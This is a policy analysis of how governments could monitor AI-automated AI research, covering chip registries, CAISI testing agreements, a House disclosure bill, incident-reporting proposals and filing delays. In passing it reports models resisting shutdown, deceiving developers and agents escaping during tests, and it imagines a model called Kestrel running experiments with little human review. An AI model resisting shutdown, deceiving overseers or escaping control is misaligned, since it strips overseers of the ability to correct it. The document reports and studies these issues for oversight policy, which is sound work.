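An agency could check what developers said about themselves against chip sales, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies make them. IFP proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, collect chipmakers' customer information and keep a registry of AI chips. It also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify where chips are, mainly to prevent smuggling. A registry of US chips would leave out those made in China, and it might not show who uses the chips, since the buyer is often a cloud company that rents them to others.

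The largest data centres are hard to hide. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, according to IFP. A site using that much power would need new power lines and permits, and satellites could photograph it. But the 28,000 chips in the earlier example would need perhaps 40 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. It would also be difficult to tell from outside whether a site was being used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

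Cloud companies have more information about who uses chips than a chip registry would, because they bill their customers. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. A chip registry might have led investigators to the data centre, but they would have needed customer records to connect it to Moonshot. The 2024 cloud proposal was meant to produce this kind of information, but it applied to American cloud companies and might not have covered a Thai one. A customer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw a large training run.

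These records would be most useful for finding secretive start-ups. If a company with no product rented 28,000 chips for three months, an agency would have good reason to ask what it was doing.

### Developers and users outside the rules

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, face the same compute thresholds as other developers. The EU exempts some free and open-source models from paperwork, but not those above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Use of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release because anyone with enough chips can cheaply modify one and use it for AI research on their own machines, where no supplier keeps a record. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model", but people could dispute whether somebody who modifies a downloaded model must also count the compute used in its original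 training.

EU law covers foreign laboratories that sell in the EU and requires them to appoint a representative there. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. A laboratory in China that sold nothing in either place would have no reason to answer regulators, and the US government would have to depend on intelligence agencies for information about it.

All four sets of rules in the table would miss a company that automated its research with someone else's model. The company could rent a frontier model and have it design and run thousands of small experiments, without ever training a model large enough to be covered. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

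If a company uses a rented model for AI research, the model's supplier would have the best evidence. An agency could ask frontier developers which customers buy unusually large amounts of inference for AI research, though this use can look much like ordinary programming. If progress depends on large experiments, the company would also have to spend heavily on chips, and the agency could find it through that spending. If small experiments are enough, the agency might not find the company at all.

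## Disclosure through voluntary testing agreements

Voluntary testing agreements could give AI developers a reason to answer an agency's questions. CAISI has signed such agreements with five frontier developers, which let it examine their models before release. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require a developer that wanted its model tested under such an agreement to also answer questions about how much AI had helped build it.

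### The agreements

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly study how to test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

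In spring 2026, CAISI signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as leading unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Automated AI research is not on the list, but the list only gives examples, so the centre's testers could still look into it.

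### The text of the bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) amends the law that governs NIST's work on AI. It assigns all its duties to NIST's director and never mentions CAISI, although the sponsors expect CAISI to do the work.

The director would have to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research. The assessment would draw on developers' disclosures, "if any", and other information. It would concern what models can do, so how much research companies actually give them would matter only as evidence of that ability. The bill sets no date for an assessment and does not require the director to send it to Congress.

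The condition on testing agreements comes next. The director could not sign an agreement to test a frontier model before deployment unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to research or develop that model. This covers any AI system, so a company could not leave out work it had done with a rival's model. The bill gives three examples of what the director might request:

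- a metric that the developer already keeps "in the ordinary course of business"
- an estimate of how far it used AI without human review
- a description of the method behind that estimate

The bill introduces all three with the words "such as any of", which makes them examples, although PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, treats them as compulsory. The director could ask for something else, such as the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, which IFP lists as a useful measure. A developer could also argue that it had met its obligation by supplying just one of the three.

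Finally, every evaluation under a new agreement would have to test whether the model can do AI research on its own. CAISI would need access only to the model, not to the company's records, so this provision is probably the most certain to produce some information.

The bill restricts only the agreements the director may sign in future. It does not address those already in force, and the 2024 agreements covered each company's later models as well as its current ones. Unless the renegotiated versions have an end date, CAISI could apparently keep testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for years without either company having to disclose anything.

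### An imagined case

Suppose a company signs a new agreement in January and finishes training a model called Heron in March. Its researchers start using Heron immediately. The company gives CAISI access in May, a month before the planned release. CAISI runs its usual tests of whether a model can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and adds the test of research ability.

NIST's director then asks how much the company used AI to build Heron. The company has no obligation until it receives this request, so a director who preferred not to know could choose never to ask. The company keeps one relevant metric, which shows that AI wrote 88% of the project's code. It sends this figure and starts work on the estimate of unreviewed use.

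AI systems made 10,000 changes to the code during the project. Engineers read 2,000 of them in full and approved another 5,000 after reading AI-written summaries. Only an automated reviewer checked the remaining 3,000. The company used AI without human review for 30% of the changes if approving a summary counts as review, and for 80% if review requires reading the code. It could even report 0% by counting its staff's examination of the finished model, before they relied on it, as review of every change.

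Each answer would be honest, because the bill does not define human review. The description of the method is probably the most useful of the three examples, because it would let CAISI see which definition the company had chosen. But CAISI could not make the company recalculate the figure to make it comparable with another developer's. The estimate also covers only code, so it would not show whether Heron's predecessor chose most of the experiments.

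The bill sets no deadline for the reply, and the director has no power to delay the release while waiting. If the reply comes in July, the company will have used Heron for four months to help build its successor, which the request does not cover. CAISI could ask about the successor only when that model came up for testing. That might never happen if the company kept the model for internal use, since the condition applies to tests before deployment. The bill does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether a model that the company's own researchers already use counts as deployed.

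A second company might keep no metric. The phrase "in the ordinary course of business" means that it would not have to create one for the government. It might still have to produce an estimate, but a duty to disclose information normally covers only information that already exists, so the company could reply that it had never made one. Developers with good records would therefore reveal the most, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep fewer records. For now, the leading developers collect such figures for their own purposes. Anthropic's ratings of 378 categories of its R&D, for example, would answer the director's request very well.

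The bill includes no penalty for a company that refuses to answer. CAISI could end the agreement, but would then lose access to the company's models. Courts often treat a memorandum of understanding as a statement of intent that neither side can enforce. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a government agency, but the bill has no audit that might expose a lie. A company could also base its estimate on a generous definition of "review" without lying.

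The bill would not require the director to publish the answers. It also does not promise companies confidentiality, although existing law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. A developer might want stronger protection before sharing details of how it does research.

### The risk of losing the tests

CAISI cannot force anyone to sign, so the condition could cost it tests that it can run today. Suppose it values the chance to test one developer's models at *T* and that developer's disclosures at *D*. Without the condition, it gets *T* from every developer. With the condition, it gets *T* + *D* from the share of developers that stay, *q*, and nothing from those that leave. The condition is worth having if

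*q* > *T* / (*T* + *D*)

If the disclosures are worth as much as the tests, CAISI gains as long as more than half the developers stay. If they are worth a quarter as much, more than 80% have to stay, so losing one developer out of five would cancel the gain. The formula treats all developers as alike, which favors the bill, because the developer that left might well be the one with the most automation to disclose.

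The loss would also extend beyond AI research. If a company objected only to questions about its R&D, the director still could not sign an agreement to test before release whether its models can help with biological weapons, because the bill has no waiver. A milder version could let the director sign anyway and record the company's refusal, which would preserve the tests and show CAISI where to look more closely.

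CAISI could still test a model after its release without the developer's help, as it can with Chinese models that anyone can download. But it would have less time to warn anybody about what it found, and it might have to test the model with its safeguards switched on.

Some evidence suggests that the largest developers want federal testing to continue. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's Amodei called in June for mandatory third-party testing. Both companies also accepted new terms when CAISI renegotiated their agreements. None of this shows that they would accept questions about their research, and they have alternatives to federal testing. AP points out that both chief executives have been promoting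 independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit or end.

Few developers would leave over such a weak condition. A company that signed would not have to disclose anything until the director asked, could choose its own definition of review and would face no fine. These weaknesses would also make the disclosures less useful. Stricter terms would increase *D* but give more companies a reason to refuse.

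### The June 2026 order on early access

On June 2, 2026, President Trump created another way for the government to see models early. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design the framework for this access. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, but NIST does not run the process.

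NIST might not have had even that role. A May draft of the order left out its parent department, Commerce, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Lawfare noted that the final order assigned the review to the security agencies, although NIST, a civilian agency, had done the government's testing until then.

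The order would add little to what officials know about automated research. Its test measures hacking ability, so in principle it could miss a model that was much better at AI research than at hacking. Officials get access to the model only in the last 30 days before its release to partners, and they don't get any record of how the company built it.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. If the framework works as the order describes, a developer that disliked the House bill's condition could decline to sign anything with NIST and instead give early access to the NSA, to which the condition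 would not apply.

Refusing the government altogether may be harder. The June order expressly avoids mandatory licensing, but ten days after signing it the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

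Lau and colleagues reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the administration would probably use such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* This threat might keep developers in testing agreements even if the agreements required disclosure. But it is not a dependable basis for monitoring, because no published rule explains what cooperation means, and a later administration could drop the threat or use it for something else.

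### The sponsors' case and the bill's prospects

Whitesides and Harrigan present the bill as a way to learn more without regulating anyone. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, says the bill creates no new mandates and keeps participation voluntary. The bill's text supports this, since a company that never signed an agreement would owe the government nothing. IFP, which wants far more information about automated research than the bill would produce, also advises against legally requiring companies to publish these metrics. The sponsors can reasonably argue that getting a little information soon is better than proposing a reporting law that never passes.

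The July break-in at Hugging Face is a less convincing argument for the bill. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides points out that no federal agency had advance visibility into the break-in, but the bill would probably not have changed that. It covers how a company built a model and what the model can do, and doesn't require the company to give notice when agents escape during its own tests.

The sponsors introduced the bill, H.R. 10180, on August 27, and the House referred it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to OurCongress' *To amend the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* (2026). In September it was still in committee, with Harrigan as its only cosponsor.

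If H.R. 10180 has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would need to reintroduce it under a new number and start again in committee. Its best chance before then is probably as part of a larger package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who leads much of the House's work on AI, said in September that several AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. The eleven bills it describes cleared the Science Committee before H.R. 10180 was introduced, so someone would have to add H.R. 10180 to the package.

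A reintroduced bill might have more support. In November Whitesides helped found a House caucus on AI safety that plans to endorse bipartisan bills. Its founding members include Harrigan, Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026).

CAISI may not need a new law to obtain the same disclosures. It has already renegotiated two agreements without one, and could ask for the disclosures the next time it discusses terms. The bill would prohibit NIST's director from signing an agreement that does not include them.

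### CAISI's standing in 2026

Whatever the agreements require, the information is useful only if CAISI can interpret it and someone in government pays attention to it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

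CAISI has also become less open. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. In August members of Congress asked why, and in November AP reported that publication had not resumed. The halt seems to have been partial. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in October CAISI and two security agencies published voluntary advice on handling agents that act outside their operators' control, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the bill does not require publication, so Congress could pass it and still learn nothing from the answers.

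Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. The arrangement could also make companies less willing to disclose information. Anthropic, for example, has been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February and might hesitate to give the same administration a detailed account of how it does research.

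CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the administration restricted them in June. Transformer found that these tests seemed to have little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between senior officials, business leaders and others with access to the president. CAISI has expert technical staff, including Paul Christiano, formerly the head of model alignment at OpenAI, and they have a strong reputation in Washington. But nobody in the government or at the companies has to act on what they find.

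### Money, staff and the British comparison

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. AP says the UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money as CAISI, and Transformer says almost six times. Allowing for the loan, both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

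The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it seems to get more out of voluntary access than CAISI does. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems privately. The UK institute's funding is probably only part of the explanation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff work closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency. The comparison suggests that a well-funded agency with good political connections can do a lot without legal powers, at least when its job is to find flaws in a model.

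IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, which would bring its budget close to that of its British counterpart. This is about $457,000 per employee, including all the agency's other expenses. IFP expects that managing a national response to automated AI research would take much more. Obernolte has suggested about $100 million. His bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent in federal law but authorise only $20 million a year, because a House rule limits how much such a bill can authorise.

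Money would not immediately solve CAISI's hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". People who move between industry and government would understand how AI companies work, but some would be questioning past or future employers.

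IFP thinks that CAISI's independence and way of working matter more than its size. It wants the agency to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place some of its staff inside the companies. These employees could learn which metrics a company keeps before NIST's director wrote a request, and might notice if the company stopped keeping one. But they would be there at the company's invitation, so they, like CAISI itself, would have a reason not to ask for too much. H.R. 10180 provides no money for any of this, so CAISI would have to pay for the trend assessments, requests and extra tests from its existing budget.

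## Mandatory reports and incident notices

If an agency had the power to demand reports, developers would have to file them whether or not they wanted CAISI to test their models, so officials could ask difficult questions without losing access. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty under current federal law to disclose it unless there has been a data breach, an effect on investors or harm to consumers.

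Most proposals for closing this gap concern incidents, in which something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. But a company could hand almost all its research to a model without an incident. An agency would have to ask companies directly and repeatedly about AI R&D automation to learn that this had happened.

### Quarterly filings and four-day notices

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a system in its August 2026 blueprint for federal AI law. In October the group published a disclosure framework. It would require major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own technology to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). If the legal wording matched that description, a company could leave out research done with a rival's model, although the Self-Improving AI Monitoring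 Act would count that research.

The August scheme adapts two forms that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Companies use Form 10-Q to report their finances quarterly and Form 8-K to tell investors about an important event, usually within four business days. AI developers would report on their research on the same two schedules, but confidentially and to a government regulator.

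Under the August blueprint, Congress would write four broad categories of AI R&D into the law, and the regulator would decide the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines. The blueprint names only one of the four, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". The choice of categories matters because only Congress could change them later. If one category covered experiments as a whole, for example, a company might report the same figure whether people or a model had chosen which experiments to run.

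The main figure in each category would be the share of compute used for autonomous work. If a company used 100 million chip-hours on experiments in a quarter, and AI agents used 60 million of those without human direction, it would report 60%. Companies could also estimate how many hours human researchers would have needed for the same work, but only as a supplement, because an examiner can check chip-hours against a computing cluster's logs but has no record of how long people would have taken. Companies would also report how much of the AI's output people examine, and whether this meets a fixed test of meaningful oversight.

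If automation changed materially between quarterly filings, the company would have to send a notice within four business days of discovering the change. The notice would contain auditable measures of the change and list any precautions the change had triggered under the company's safety framework.

Deciding what counts as material is the hard part. The SEC already requires public companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) uses that rule as a model for AI. Companies and courts have had decades to work out what matters to an investor, but they have no such experience with automated research. The regulator would therefore probably need a numerical threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in any category since the last filing. A company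 whose share rose by nine points every quarter would never have to send a notice, but its quarterly filings would show the rise.

The regulator would keep the filings under security controls, and they would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries for the safety category only, along with a yearly report combining all the companies' figures. With so few companies covered, even a combined figure could reveal one company's data. If five developers filed and four published their own numbers, anyone could work out the fifth's from the average.

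A developer would face penalties for knowingly making a false statement or failing to keep the required records. A company could not protect itself by keeping fewer records, as it could under the House bill. A company that corrected its own mistakes in good faith would not be penalised for them, and no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But the regulator could still penalise a company for ignoring its own safety framework if a truthful filing showed that it had done so.

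The group wants separate filings for only one risk, automated research, partly because it could advance faster than the government is scheduled to revise safety standards. The group wants the filings to start early, while people still oversee much of the work. The filings would also help with the dispute over bottlenecks, because companies now hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

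### Incident laws and company proposals

Among the bills in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to requiring reports on the use of AI in AI research and development. Its sponsor is Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable activity would include theft of a model, an attempt by a model to resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. If there were evidence that a model could improve itself autonomously, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

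The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is broader but would require less information about research. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23 with bipartisan support. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a June draft that would have required large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, as described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

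Saxena reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Like H.R. 10180, both bills will lapse on January 3 unless they become law first. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Mark Warner that would set up voluntary incident reporting. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a September Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

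For now, compulsory reporting in the United States comes from state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a quarterly filing on internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office.

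These summaries concern possible catastrophes, such as an accident that kills more than 50 people, so a company does not have to state how much of its research is done by AI. SB 53's incident reports are even narrower, mainly covering injuries, deaths and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. New York's law, which takes effect in January, will be similar but will give companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

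Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. Before putting a model on the market, signatories give the European AI Office a report on the model's most serious risks. The capabilities they are supposed to consider include the ability to automate AI research. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

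OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed federal laws. OpenAI's June blueprint would write the main state laws into federal law and then override the states' own laws. It would also make CAISI responsible for measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, focuses on when the government may stop a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes independent evaluators under the Commerce Department who would judge whether a model posed an imminent danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation has criticised the draft's approach to safety standards, outside checks and state laws.

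| | Who files | What about AI R&D | When | To whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A handful of the largest developers | Compute share of autonomous work; extent of human review | Quarterly, and four business days after discovering a material change | Federal regulator | Penalties for false statements or missing records |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself | Seven days after discovery | Commerce Department | None in the sponsor's announcement |
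| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties varying by size | Only what bears on catastrophic risk or an incident | After serious incidents, with continuing assessments | Federal government and licensed auditors | Auditors can lose their licences |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months; 15 days for incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
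| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Only what bears on catastrophic risk or an incident | 72 hours for incidents | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Ability to automate AI R&D, as a source of risk | Before a model goes on the market; 2 to 15 days for incidents | European AI Office | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
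| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers covered by the state laws it would copy | CAISI would measure recursive self-improvement | As in the state laws | CAISI, for measurement | As in the state laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators | Only what bears on an imminent catastrophe | When danger is imminent | Commerce Department | A court can halt the model |

### A model that runs most of the experiments

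Suppose that all these proposals were law and that on January 2, 2027, a Saturday, a large developer put an unreleased model called Kestrel in charge of most of its experiments. Kestrel chooses and runs these experiments, and staff read a weekly summary. Nothing escapes and nobody is hurt.

Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation scheme, the company would have to report this. If managers confirmed on Monday that Kestrel was running most experiments, the notice would be due on Friday, January 8. The next quarterly filing would then show how much compute Kestrel was using.

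Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the government would probably also learn about Kestrel, perhaps sooner. The company must report evidence of what a model *can* do, so the seven-day reporting period might have started in December, when tests first showed that Kestrel could manage a research programme. But Commerce would have to designate the model first, and it might not know that an unreleased model existed. The bill's definition also refers to abilities that internal models have shown unprompted, so the company could argue that Kestrel runs experiments only because its staff asked it to.

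The FRONTIER Act would not require an incident report, because there has been no incident. Neither would the New York law, although it would have been in force for a day. The FRONTIER Act's auditors might come across Kestrel when they next reviewed the company's risk plan.

California might learn something from the company's next quarterly summary if the company had assessed the risk of using Kestrel internally. But the company could truthfully write that it saw little risk of a catastrophe without mentioning Kestrel's experiments. If it did mention them, the summary would go to a state emergency office rather than CAISI.

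The European AI Office would learn about Kestrel's abilities before the developer put the model on the market, but might never learn about them if the developer kept the model for research. OpenAI's blueprint would help only if CAISI had regular access to the developer's internal data. Anthropic's draft bill would hardly apply, because a laboratory quietly running experiments does not pose the kind of imminent danger the bill describes.

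The federal government would probably learn about Kestrel within days under only two of the eight schemes, neither of which is law. Of those two, only the Americans for Responsible Innovation scheme would also show whether Kestrel's role was growing.

### Reporting delays

Without the four-day notice, the regulator would have to rely on the slower quarterly filings. The group would let the regulator set the filing deadline, but the SEC gives large companies 40 days after the end of a quarter to file a 10-Q. With the same deadline, a change made on January 2 would be reported on May 10, 128 days later. The average delay would be about 85 days, made up of half a quarter before the quarter ends and the 40 days allowed for filing.

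Kestrel could have helped finish its own replacement before the regulator read about it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, software capabilities would grow by about 50% in 128 days, and cybersecurity capabilities by about 80%.

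Averaging adds to the problem. Suppose agents used 10% of the company's experimental compute until the end of February and 70% from March 1. If total use stayed level, the quarterly figure would be 31%. The regulator would see a rise, but in May it would still think that people were directing most of the work. Asking for monthly figures in the same quarterly filing would fix this with almost no extra work.

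The regulator could also ask for monthly filings, due ten days after the month ended. It would then learn of the January 2 change on February 10, after 39 days, but companies would have to file three times as often. A reliable four-day notice would be faster and cheaper, but the four days start only when the company discovers the change. It is easy to notice that one model was put in charge on a particular day. If staff gradually stopped checking a model's choices over several months, there might be no particular day when anyone discovered the change. Quarterly filings are mainly useful for catching this kind of gradual change.

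### What a filing could trigger

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting the regulator examine a company, or send in an accredited private examiner, whenever the company's filing raises questions. The findings could lead to stricter reporting requirements for the company and tougher safety standards in the next revision.

They could also lead to a halt in development. Every developer's safety framework would have to cover automated research and specify when the company must respond and when it must stop. If Kestrel's new role crossed one of these thresholds, the company would have to take the precautions it had promised. The group thinks that if the regulator and the company disagreed about whether those precautions were good enough, development should stop until they settled the matter.

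The government could also issue an emergency order, but Kestrel alone would probably not justify one, because a high percentage in a filing is not evidence of harm. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The other proposals offer less. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence agencies and the police, and would ensure that Congress is told about the most serious ones. Moran has also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Lau and colleagues list it among the July bills that would go further than the White House, for example by requiring a way to shut down the most powerful systems.

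Anthropic's draft would allow a halt only if a model threatened to cause $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such powers, an agency could receive a worrying report about automated research and be unable to do anything useful about it for months.

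IFP suggests deciding on the response in advance. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for how much of each is too much. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute out of that research. The company could reassign both to serving customers, building new applications, or research that makes further automation safer.

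Agreeing on thresholds early might be easier than arguing about a slowdown later. People who think full automation is decades away lose nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it happens, and people who expect it next year get a plan. The rule also wouldn't necessarily make progress slower than it is today. If automation made research four times as fast and the company then moved half its research compute elsewhere, progress might still be twice as fast as before, assuming it is proportional to compute.

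IFP has not said what the thresholds should be, and it leaves open which activities they should cover. A threshold on all automated research would also catch safety work, which IFP wants to encourage. The separate safety category in the Americans for Responsible Innovation filings would help with this. Thresholds would also give companies a reason to report low figures. If the limit were half of all compute, a company at 55% could have an employee approve Kestrel's experiments in batches, then reclassify some of them as human-directed. The regulator would need a strict definition of approval before attaching consequences to the figure.

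### Secrecy, cost and misuse

Companies have good reason to worry about handing over these figures, because a rival that knew how much compute a laboratory gave its agents, and for which kinds of research, could infer what was working. The promise of confidentiality keeps the regulator from publishing the figures but doesn't protect them from theft. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders then used. These figures are worth far less to a thief, though, than the model itself or the code that trained it. The regulator could reduce the risk further by leaving the detailed logs with the company and inspecting them there.

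Cost is a weaker objection. If a developer assigned ten people to the filings at $500,000 each, the total of $5 million would be 5% of the smallest training budget the scheme covers and 0.5% of a $1 billion budget. The largest developers already collect similar figures for their own use. Labelling every experiment as autonomous or human-directed might slow researchers down more than the filings would, though software could do much of the labelling.

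The risk that officials will misuse the filings is harder to address. The blueprint suggests the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, as one agency that could run the whole system. An administration hostile to a company could use that company's filings to learn which restrictions would hurt it most. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes limiting the regulator's powers by law and having courts review emergency orders. But this would not stop other officials from using the information under other laws, as they did in June. Congress could bar the regulator from sharing filings for any purpose not listed in the statute, a stricter rule than the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

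The group also wants the whole system to expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. That would limit the damage from a bad design, but an administration could still use the system against a company it dislikes for years before it expired.

### Whether it is too early for rules

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that officials can design good standards now. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, similarly worries that trying to write perfect, permanent rules into law will not work. He prefers to let licensed private verifiers compete to find better methods. Competition may well suit audits, but it suits reporting less well because an agency needs figures it can compare.

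Ball's doubt is a weaker objection to reporting than to safety standards. A company required to count its chip-hours can still choose how to do its research, and a poor measure would waste some time without making any model more dangerous. It could still mislead people, especially if thresholds depended on it. That is a reason to collect figures for a year or two before attaching consequences to them, and to let the regulator change the measures without going back to Congress.

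IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish information about automation. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to be transparent about incidents, how they manage the risks of automated research, and how they intend their models to behave. Requiring companies to publish research metrics would fit poorly with IFP's general tests for policy, one of which is that costs should be low even if the risks turn out to be small. Foreign competitors would also see the figures, and companies might adjust their research to improve them.

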